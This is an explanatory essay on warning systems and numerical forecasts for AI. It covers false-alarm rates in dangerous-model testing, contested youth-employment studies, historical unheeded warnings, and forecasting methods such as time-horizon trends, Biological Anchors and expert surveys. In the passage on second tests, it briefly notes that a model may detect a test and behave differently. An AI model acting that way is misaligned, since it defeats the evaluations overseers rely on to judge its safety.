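Only about 15% of the alarms are true, even though the test sounds like a good one. Harmless models are so much more common that the small fraction that set off false alarms outnumber the dangerous models the test catches. An alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 15%, while the absence of one lowers it to about 0.2%. If 10 in every 100 models were dangerous, half the alarms would be true. Nobody knows what share of real AI models are dangerous, though it presumably rises as they become more capable.

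Is it worth acting on an alarm that is probably false? Let F be the cost of a false alarm, such as a month's delay to a harmless product, and M the cost of a miss. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, ignoring the alarm costs pM on average and acting on it needlessly costs (1 − p)F. Acting is therefore better when

p > F / (F + M)

At p = 0.155, that means acting whenever a miss would do more than about 5.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. For most of the dangers in the companies' frameworks, the ratio is surely far higher.

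Testers can use the same reasoning to decide how sensitive to make the test. The table compares three invented settings for 100 models, 2 of them dangerous. One false alarm counts as one unit of loss, and acting on a true alarm is assumed to prevent the harm.

| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are true | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | if it costs 100 | if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
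| Strict | 60% | 2% | 38% | 10 | 82 | 802 |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 15% | 12 | 30 | 210 |
| Sensitive | 99% | 40% | 5% | 39 | 41 | 59 |

Each setting does the least total harm under one of the three assumptions about how bad a miss would be. If a miss would be a catastrophe, the sensitive setting is best, even though 95% of its alarms are false.

That calculation leaves out how people react to false alarms. Suppose that after dozens of them, managers ignore half the alarms from the sensitive test. About one dangerous model in every hundred then gets through, and at 1,000 per miss the total rises from 59 to about 1,030. The middle setting would have been much better, provided managers still took its alarms seriously.

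A second test reduces false alarms. If every model the first test flags goes through another test of the same quality, and the two tests make their errors independently, about 62% of the models that fail both are dangerous, but the pair catches only 81% of dangerous models. The errors may not be independent, because a model that detects one test may well detect the other. It is better to let the first alarm trigger a minor measure, such as stricter access rules while further tests run, and to keep more disruptive measures for a confirmed result. That lowers F, so people will tolerate more false alarms.

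OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early language model, shows how little harm a doubtful alarm can do. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. Critics called this hype. OpenAI released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear looks exaggerated in hindsight, but the delay lasted only nine months and affected a research model that few people needed.

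### Young workers and a signal in dispute

Outside the laboratory, people can disagree about what an indicator measures. The clearest current example is the employment of young workers. If AI is going to replace office workers, the first sign should be less hiring of beginners, who do the routine tasks. Three studies in 2026 looked for this sign in three countries and found different results.

The strongest sign comes from the United States. *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), had put the relative decline at 13%. It used monthly records from ADP, a payroll company that covers millions of American workers, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could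 do. It also controlled for anything that affected a whole firm at once, so a company cutting staff everywhere would not count as evidence that AI was reducing employment.

The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but it found no fall in the total number of people employed. These findings are compatible. If young permanent recruits make up 4% of an occupation's workforce each year and employers hire 10% fewer of them, the workforce shrinks by only 0.4% in a year, which is hard to distinguish from other changes. A drop in hiring could be an early sign of job losses, or it could reverse before any losses appear.

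Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada fell, but it also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as it would in a weak economy. AI could still have contributed to the decline. If, for example, hiring fell by 20% in exposed jobs and by 15% in the others, AI might explain the five-point difference, but someone who looked only at exposed jobs would attribute the whole 20% decline to AI.

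Timing alone doesn't show whether AI has reduced programmers' employment. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while interest rates were rising quickly and technology companies were beginning to cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Programmers are highly exposed to AI, but they also work in the industry where that reversal was sharpest.

It would help if researchers wrote down in advance which results would favour each explanation. If high interest rates caused the gap, it should shrink once borrowing becomes cheaper, and it should be about as large at firms that don't use AI as at firms that do. If AI caused it, the gap should be widest where AI does the task instead of helping a person do it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found the declines concentrated in such occupations, which supports the AI explanation. Together, the three studies suggest that AI has probably had a real effect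 on some American beginners, but they give little support to a warning of general unemployment. This evidence justifies collecting the same hiring data in every country, but not rebuilding an education system.

### Warnings that people do not act on

The classic study of unheeded warnings, Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), separates *signals*, the clues to a particular danger, from *noise*, the irrelevant or contradictory information around them. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941. In September Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. The meaning seemed plain after the attack, but at the time Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports. Officers in Washington attributed the request to Japanese thoroughness and didn't send it on to the commanders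 in Hawaii.

Washington did send a "war warning" on 27 November, but it named places such as the Philippines as likely targets. The army commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage and parked his aircraft close together so that they were easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. False alarms did damage as well. In the week before the attack, the fleet's staff had checked seven false reports of submarines near the harbour. On the morning of 7 December, a destroyer reported attacking a submarine about an hour before the planes arrived, and the admiral was still waiting for confirmation when the bombing began.

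In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts doubted that better analysts would solve the problem Wohlstetter described. He argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, the crucial mistakes most often came from the leaders who received the warnings. Leaders must decide while the evidence is ambiguous and acting has serious downsides, so they fall back on what they already believe. Betts thought every organisational cure had side effects. For example, an agency can appoint someone to argue against the majority, but colleagues soon learn to treat the objections as routine. He concluded that some failures are inevitable and that governments should prepare to survive them.

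Britain's plans for pandemic influenza, the top risk on its register, failed against COVID-19 even though nobody had disputed the danger of a pandemic. The government's 2011 strategy assumed that trying to stop a new virus from spreading would be futile and concentrated on coping with the consequences. In October 2016 the government rehearsed a severe influenza outbreak in an exercise called Cygnus. The official report concluded that the country's plans could not meet the extreme demands of such a pandemic and listed 22 lessons. Officials had not finished acting on most of them when COVID-19 arrived. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (2024) found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and that planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union had drawn staff away from pandemic preparations.

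The government heard the warning, accepted it and even tested its plans, but nobody had both the money and the duty to finish the job by a certain date. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments likewise need to know, well before an AI model crosses a threshold, who will act and with what authority. Otherwise officials can argue about where the threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, until it is too late to act. In their small pilot, getting institutions ready to respond and arranging joint action between countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies they tried. If a larger study found the same, a government could start on both before it had settled how likely each danger was.

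Some warnings about AI also arrive without evidence that the recipient can check. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) discusses his warning alongside a METR study of research at Anthropic. The company had removed the most important evidence from the study, citing trade secrets. An official who receives such a warning can do little except decide whether to trust the person giving it. METR's access currently depends on the companies' goodwill. Inspectors with a legal right to see the evidence, as bank examiners have, could check the warning for the official.

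### When a heeded warning looks false

A warning that people act on can damage the reputation of whoever gave it. In the spring of 1973, Israel saw signs of an Egyptian attack and raised its readiness at considerable expense. No attack came. The preparations may have deterred Egypt, or Egypt may never have meant to attack then. When similar signs appeared that autumn, Israel's leaders remembered the expense and delayed full mobilisation until the morning of 6 October. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon.

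When warnings are judged by whether harm followed, a warning office looks less accurate the better its government responds. Suppose an office issues 20 warnings, of which 10 are correct, and the government prevents the harm in 8 of those 10 cases. Harm follows only 2 of the 20 warnings, so the office seems to be right 10% of the time when it was right half the time.

The office can protect itself by writing down, when it issues the warning, what it expects to happen if nobody acts and what evidence would show that harm was averted. This is fairly easy for software flaws, because some organisations always install a fix late. If attackers break into those organisations but fail to break into the ones that installed it promptly, the warning was right. A developer that holds back a dangerous model has no such comparison group, but it can count the attempts at misuse that its safeguards block.

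## How are numerical forecasts of AI made?

The forecast inside an early-warning system covers only a few months, but people who plan power stations, degree courses or treaties have to look years ahead. Forecasters can give them a number by extending a trend, calculating when computing power will reach a required amount, surveying experts, or pooling the judgements of a crowd. The arithmetic is fairly easy in every case, and most disagreements are about each method's assumption, shown in the right-hand column.

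| Method | Data | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Past measurements of one quantity | Whatever drove the growth will go on driving it at the same pace |
| Compute-based model | Spending on AI, chip prices, gains in efficiency, and an estimate of the computing power required | The estimate of what is required is roughly right, and more computing power makes AI more capable |
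| Expert survey | Answers from AI researchers | People who understand AI can also predict it, and they all understand the question in the same way |
| Crowd or market | Repeated forecasts from many people, with points or money at stake | Their errors differ enough to cancel out |

### Extending a trend

If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, a forecaster needs only its present value and its doubling time. For the task time horizon,

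h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the time horizon now, d is the doubling time in months, and h(t) is the time horizon t months from now. Rearranging the formula gives the wait until the time horizon reaches some length H:

t = d · log₂(H / h₀)

In April 2026 the longest measured time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Eight hours, a full working day, is 5.3 times as long, or 2.4 doublings away. Reaching it would take about 17 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months, and about 10 months if it doubles every four.

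Most people who forecast the same milestone that spring expected it later. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) answer questions about AI every month. The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

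These dates fit poorly with the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026, which were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Growing from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December requires a doubling time of almost exactly seven months. Eight hours is only 1.2 doublings beyond that, so an expert who expected 3.4 hours in December 2026 and eight hours in mid-2030 would have expected the doubling time to lengthen to nearly three years. Perhaps no single expert held both views, since the medians come from separate questions. But anyone who plans around the 2030 date is assuming that growth will slow sharply.

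The slowdown had not begun by May. On the 8th, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That passed the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months to go. It also changes the extrapolation:

| Starting point | Doubling time | Date of an eight-hour time horizon |
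|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours, 20 April 2026 | 7 months | September 2027 |
| 1.5 hours, 20 April 2026 | 4 months | February 2027 |
| 3.1 hours, 8 May 2026 | 7 months | February 2027 |
| 3.1 hours, 8 May 2026 | 4 months | October 2026 |

One new model moved the forecast date four to seven months earlier, because a forecaster who starts from the latest record also extrapolates whatever was unusual about it. Fitting a trend line to many models by release date is safer.

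The time horizons of later models can be estimated indirectly. The research group Epoch AI combines results from about 40 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Naam's November 2026 critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the 80% time horizon doubled with roughly every five ECI points among the models that METR has tested. His figures imply a time horizon of almost nine hours by that autumn. This estimate is converted from ECI scores rather than measured, but if it is right, the fastest row of the table was the most accurate.

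### Which doubling time?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon so that researchers could compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 on one scale. The seven-month doubling time came from models released since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

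The estimated doubling time depends on the period measured and the tasks used. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. For models released since 2023, METR estimated 165 days on its old set of tasks and 131 days on the enlarged set of January 2026, a drop of a fifth that required no new models. Over the whole period since 2019, both sets gave about 196 days.

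A forecaster choosing between the fast and the slow rate needs a view about what causes them. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the fast rate would end in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A company could easily increase this training tenfold while it used a small part of the computing budget, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The argument is sensible, but Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* still described a four-month doubling time in July.

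The shape of the curve is uncertain too. METR compared several shapes using data on models released up to March 2025, and steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. An S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, looks like steady doubling in its early part. With data from only that part, a small change in the data greatly changes the estimated ceiling, so forecasters cannot tell from the data when a slowdown will come.

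METR's data can't rule out a speed-up either. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. After a year the time horizon has doubled 3.4 times, compared with 3 times if every doubling took four months, and that difference is too small to detect in METR's data. After three years it has doubled 22 times instead of 9, and at 40 months the formula gives an infinite number of doublings. Two forecasters can therefore agree about every measurement so far and still make very different forecasts for 2029.

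Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon may be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling is equally hard. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

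This seems to strengthen the case that AI has sped up. By the figures Lee lists, the 50% time horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months over a range where gains were mostly easy. Gains were harder from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, yet the doubling time was under five months even if Opus 4.6's horizon was only 5 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval.

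### What the trend is a trend of

A correct extrapolation of AI's time horizon in software may not hold for other fields. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's time horizon in some field is a hundredth of its time horizon in software, that field is 6.6 doublings behind. Reaching today's software level would take a little over two years if the time horizon doubled every four months, or almost four years if it doubled every seven months.

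Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. None of the tasks involves dealing with other people or AI agents, and mistakes have consequences in few of them. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. This sampling problem probably affects the level of the trend more than its slope. The first objection is more serious, because a model could keep improving at tidy tasks but improve slowly at the rest.

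Data from inside AI companies support him to some extent. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. He puts the benchmark-based estimate at 33 times OpenAI's figure, a gap of five doublings, and finds that the gap is growing. Progress on real work has still been fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Forecasters of research work should extrapolate from these figures, even though they cover only seven months.

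Extending a trend can produce an absurd forecast, as Anthropic's revenue shows. Over five and a half months it grew at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year, and by May 2026 it was running at $47 billion a year. Wiblin calculates that if this growth continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal today's world economy in early 2028. The arithmetic is correct, but the result isn't believable because people know roughly what limits a company's sales. Forecasters know much less about what limits AI's abilities, so they find it harder to tell when an extrapolation of those abilities has become absurd.

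### Biological Anchors

A trend line doesn't show how much is enough. Someone who wants to know when AI will match people at most work has to decide which point on the line corresponds to that. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed using the human brain as a guide. Her draft report, usually called Biological Anchors, measured everything in computing power, or *compute*. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation. The calculation went roughly as follows:

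1. Estimate how much computing a human brain does. Cotra's central figure was about 10^15 FLOP per second, with a wide margin of error.
2. Use biology to guess how much compute it would take to train an AI of similar ability. One guess was the computing a brain does while growing up: 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, makes 10^24 FLOP. Another was all the computing done by animals' nervous systems in the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. In between were neural networks that do about as much computing per second as a brain, with different assumptions about how much practice they need.
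3. Weight these guesses, the "anchors", by how plausible they seem, and combine them into one probability distribution. Cotra gave most of the weight to the brain-sized networks.
4. Reduce the requirement year by year, because researchers keep finding ways to train the same AI with less compute.
5. Project how much compute a developer could afford each year, from the price of chips and the amount that companies would be willing to spend.
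6. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that a developer could by then afford. The total passed 50% in the early 2050s.

Steps 4 and 5 can be combined into *effective compute*, the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. If effective compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g every year, it reaches a requirement R after

T = log(R / C₀) / log(g)

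years. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Suppose an AI that matches people needs 10^35 FLOP by the methods of 2020, which is a trillion times as much. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the wait is just under 12 years. If it grows 4.7-fold, the wait is 18.

At the faster rate, a tenfold error in R moves the forecast date by only a year, while an error in g, the growth rate, lengthens or shortens the entire wait. The largest error turned out to be in g, although critics at the time mostly attacked the anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that machines would use compute so differently from brains that the comparison was worthless.

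### What went wrong with it

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews each part of the forecast using a 2025 report card by John Crox, who drew on Epoch AI's data. Cotra came close on companies' spending and on the price of compute, which was impressive because she made the forecast before the boom in data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Her serious error was in algorithmic progress, the gain in efficiency from better methods, which she assumed to be about 30% a year. Epoch's estimate is about 200%. In the example above, replacing 200% with 30% lowers growth from 10.7-fold to 4.7-fold and adds six years.

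The error arose because Cotra relied mainly on a single study of image recognition and then adjusted its result in the wrong direction. The study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, a gain of roughly 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for advanced AI, on the reasonable ground that researchers improve fastest on narrow problems with clear benchmarks. Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, so she should have assumed faster progress for advanced AI. She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

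Astral Codex Ten describes the anchors themselves as a success because they roughly match how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. This is weak support, because how far AI still seems to have to go is the kind of judgement the anchors were supposed to replace, and nobody can check R until somebody builds the AI.

By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. According to Mother Jones, Cotra, by then at METR, said in November 2026 that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year.

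### Adding feedback: Davidson and the AI Futures Model

Biological Anchors treated progress as the product of people and money. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the possibility that AI would do some of the research. As AI does a larger share of the work, research speeds up and produces better AI, which can then do even more of it. According to Astral Codex Ten, this addition moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

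The result depends on how strong each link in the loop is. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates three links: how much extra research labour a better AI supplies, how much that labour adds to total research effort when compute for experiments is limited, and how much progress the extra effort produces. If any link is weak enough, the loop fades out instead of accelerating. A forecaster can at least look for evidence on each link separately, which is better than guessing a date.

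The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, built its AI Futures Model around an earlier milestone, the *Automated Coder*. This is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The model estimates how much effective compute such an AI requires and when a company will have that much. It then simulates how automated coding and AI's growing skill at choosing experiments would speed up later AI progress.

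At first the builders based the requirement on METR's time horizons. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. So in 2026 they added two alternatives. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up that company's programmers.

A simplified version of the uplift method extrapolates the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that the present uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would provide an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

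The forecast depends on the starting value for uplift, and estimates of that value differ widely. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believed was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. The forecast wait is 33 months with a starting uplift of 1.2 and 13 months with a starting uplift of 4.

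Kokotajlo drew some confidence from getting almost the same date with three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue. The agreement would count for more if different people had set the inputs, because he chose them for all three methods by judgement. The builders acknowledge that they may have leaned towards values that fitted their existing beliefs.

### Asking the experts

Surveys don't need a model. Katja Grace and colleagues have run the largest ones. In 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences responded, about 15% of those contacted. They were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

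The headline date is calculated, and perhaps no respondent gave it. Each person supplied three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In the 2022 survey, it reached 50% in 2060. The wait for a 50% chance therefore fell from 38 years to 24 between two surveys a year apart. ChatGPT came out between the two, and it is hard to believe that the respondents' knowledge of the remaining obstacles had changed that much.

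Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a very similar question about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The average forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for tasks. Respondents may have allowed for the time employers would need to adopt the machines, but the questions told them to consider only feasibility. If they followed that instruction, the two sets of answers contradict each other. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better can also do every occupation better, and the second date should be no later than the first.

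Respondents may have thought of exam questions and coding problems when they read "every task", and of nurses and plumbers when they read "every occupation". Smaller changes to the question also matter. The researchers asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance within a given number of years. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing move the result by 10 to 15 years, although anyone with a settled opinion would give matching answers to both questions. Many respondents seem to have no date in mind until somebody asks, and then to make one up from cues in the question.

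The surveys still show changes in opinion when researchers keep the wording the same. The forecast date for full automation also moved 48 years earlier between the two surveys, so the shift towards earlier dates doesn't depend on one phrase.

A panel can track opinion more precisely by asking the same people again. In 2025 and again in Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. About three-quarters of them changed their answer by less than one level over the nine months, so the rise came from many small revisions and a few large ones.

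### Pooling many forecasts

When several people forecast the same event, someone has to combine their answers into one forecast. Suppose three forecasters give a 5%, a 10% and a 60% chance that a law will pass. The mean is 25% and the median is 10%. Many forecasting researchers prefer to convert each probability into odds, p/(1 − p), take the geometric mean and convert back, which gives 17%. The median ignores how far the third forecast is from the others, which is useful if that forecaster misread the question but loses information if he has learned something from the minister.

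A pooled forecast can also be too close to 50%. If ten people each say 70% for ten unrelated reasons, their combined evidence justifies more than 70%. Teams in the US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments of the early 2010s therefore pushed their averages towards 0% or 100%, which is called *extremising*. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%. Extremising helps only if people have different evidence, so the average should stay at 70% if all ten have read the same article.

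The same condition limits what pooling can do in general. If n forecasters each make errors with variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the forecasts of a hundred people cuts the typical error by 90% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 29% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, adding a million more forecasters barely helps. People who forecast AI read the same posts and look at the same METR chart, so their errors are probably well correlated.

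Platforms such as Metaculus, which shows a median weighted towards recent forecasts, use scores to reward care and honesty. (They now also let AI systems compete.) The Brier score does this because no forecaster can improve her expected score by misreporting. If she believes the chance is q and reports p, she expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q. A rule with this property is called *proper*. Scoring by the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome would not be proper: someone who believed 70% would do best to report 100%.

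In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 30 cents, anyone who thinks the chance is higher than 30% expects to profit by buying, and the buying pushes up the price. The price then serves as a pooled estimate of the probability, in which people who are confident or rich count for more.

Neither incentive works well for distant events. A forecaster who gives a date in the 2040s will wait a long time for her score. In a market, traders who agreed that an event had an even chance of happening within ten years would pay only about 34 cents for a contract worth $1 if they could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A reader who took that price as a probability would underestimate the chance by 16 percentage points. Some markets correct for this by paying interest on stakes, but there is no correction for the risk that a trader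 who bets on a catastrophe won't survive to collect.

### Questions that somebody can settle

Forecasts can be scored or paid out only if the question has a definite answer, and writing such a question usually means replacing a broad concept with a narrower one. Metaculus's main question on artificial general intelligence requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on two benchmarks and assemble a detailed model car from its instructions. An AI could take over most office work and still be unable to assemble the car. The date that journalists quote as the crowd's forecast for general intelligence therefore depends partly on when forecasters expect robots to handle objects well enough.

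The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked its panel whether, before 2100, more than half the panellists would agree that an AI meeting a set standard exists. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This question stays closer to what people care about, but nobody will test every occupation, so the answer will depend on the panellists' opinions.

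Even a forecasting question about a measurement needs detailed rules for settling it. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% time horizon of 4 hours, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports 3 hours 6 minutes. The answer to a question on whether any model would pass 3.5 hours by June 2026 would have depended on which figure counted. Its author would have had to specify the publisher, the version of the test and the date of the reading, and say how to settle the question if the tasks became too easy to produce a reading.

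### Conditional forecasts

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one outcome assuming that another event occurs. For example, the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists and, assuming this happened, a median date of 2050, meaning a 50% chance by then. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it would be a mistake to report it as 50%. On the same assumption, experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which is 60% overall, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

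The AI Futures Project's dates are also conditional on companies developing AI as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slowed development, a later arrival would not count against the forecast.

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to make conditional forecasts to help people choose between policies. A minister deciding whether her government should sign a treaty can't base that choice on a single 20% chance of disaster. She needs to know the chance if the government signs and the chance if it doesn't. Forecasters can estimate both, and the organisers later score only the forecast whose condition came true. A conditional market similarly refunds every trade tied to the condition that wasn't met.

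Comparing forecasts of the risk of an AI disaster with and without a treaty can be badly misleading, because governments don't sign treaties at random. Suppose AI is equally likely to prove dangerous or fairly safe. A treaty cuts the risk of a disaster by a third in both cases, from 30% to 20% if AI is dangerous and from 3% to 2% if it is safe. Governments can partly tell which case they are in, so they sign 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. Perfectly accurate forecasters would then put the risk at about 16% with a treaty and 8% without one. The treaty would seem to double the risk because governments mostly sign it when AI is dangerous.

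Forecasters can reduce this problem by also conditioning on the state of the world. For example, they might ask for the chance of disaster with and without a treaty, assuming in both cases that AI agents have already caused a serious accident. But each added condition makes the question less likely to ever be scored. A cleaner solution is to make the decision by lottery. This works for small matters, such as which of two safety tests a laboratory runs first, but no government will accept it for a treaty.

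## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Most forecasts of AI are about dates that have not arrived yet, and many older ones were too vague to score. The existing records cover only a few years and a few hundred forecasters. Forecasters badly underestimated benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022. In 2025 they came close on most benchmarks but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn.

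### Progress that forecasters missed

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned from the platform Hypermind. One question was about MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but a model reached 50%. They had not expected that score until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even 2025 surprisingly early. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. They slightly overestimated progress on a third benchmark, which measured how well image-recognition systems resist deliberately altered pictures.

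A larger test began in the month that the MATH forecast failed. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 people, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that then occurred:

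| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvements in language models lay behind all four results, so each group made something closer to one large error than four separate ones. Treating the results as independent would exaggerate the superforecasters' error, because their numbers would then imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The error was still serious, because anyone in the tournament could have looked up the MATH result before forecasts closed in October.

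The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, which advanced quickly, but perhaps only because they were more optimistic about technology. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule must have failed on the AI benchmarks, but it did well overall because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially,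 but it still did not beat extending the current trend.

The organisers also checked whether people's accuracy on short-range questions was related to their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. So far, then, a good score on short-range questions gives no reason to trust someone's estimate of the risk of extinction. This was a weak test, though, because only a few of the questions concerned AI and none concerned anything close to a catastrophe.

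### A good year for benchmark forecasts

Around the end of 2024, the organisation AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress over the following year. The 421 participants came mainly through social media and a newsletter, and they expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the results. Some participants also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and the last column shows how often it did.

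| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; skilled humans score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
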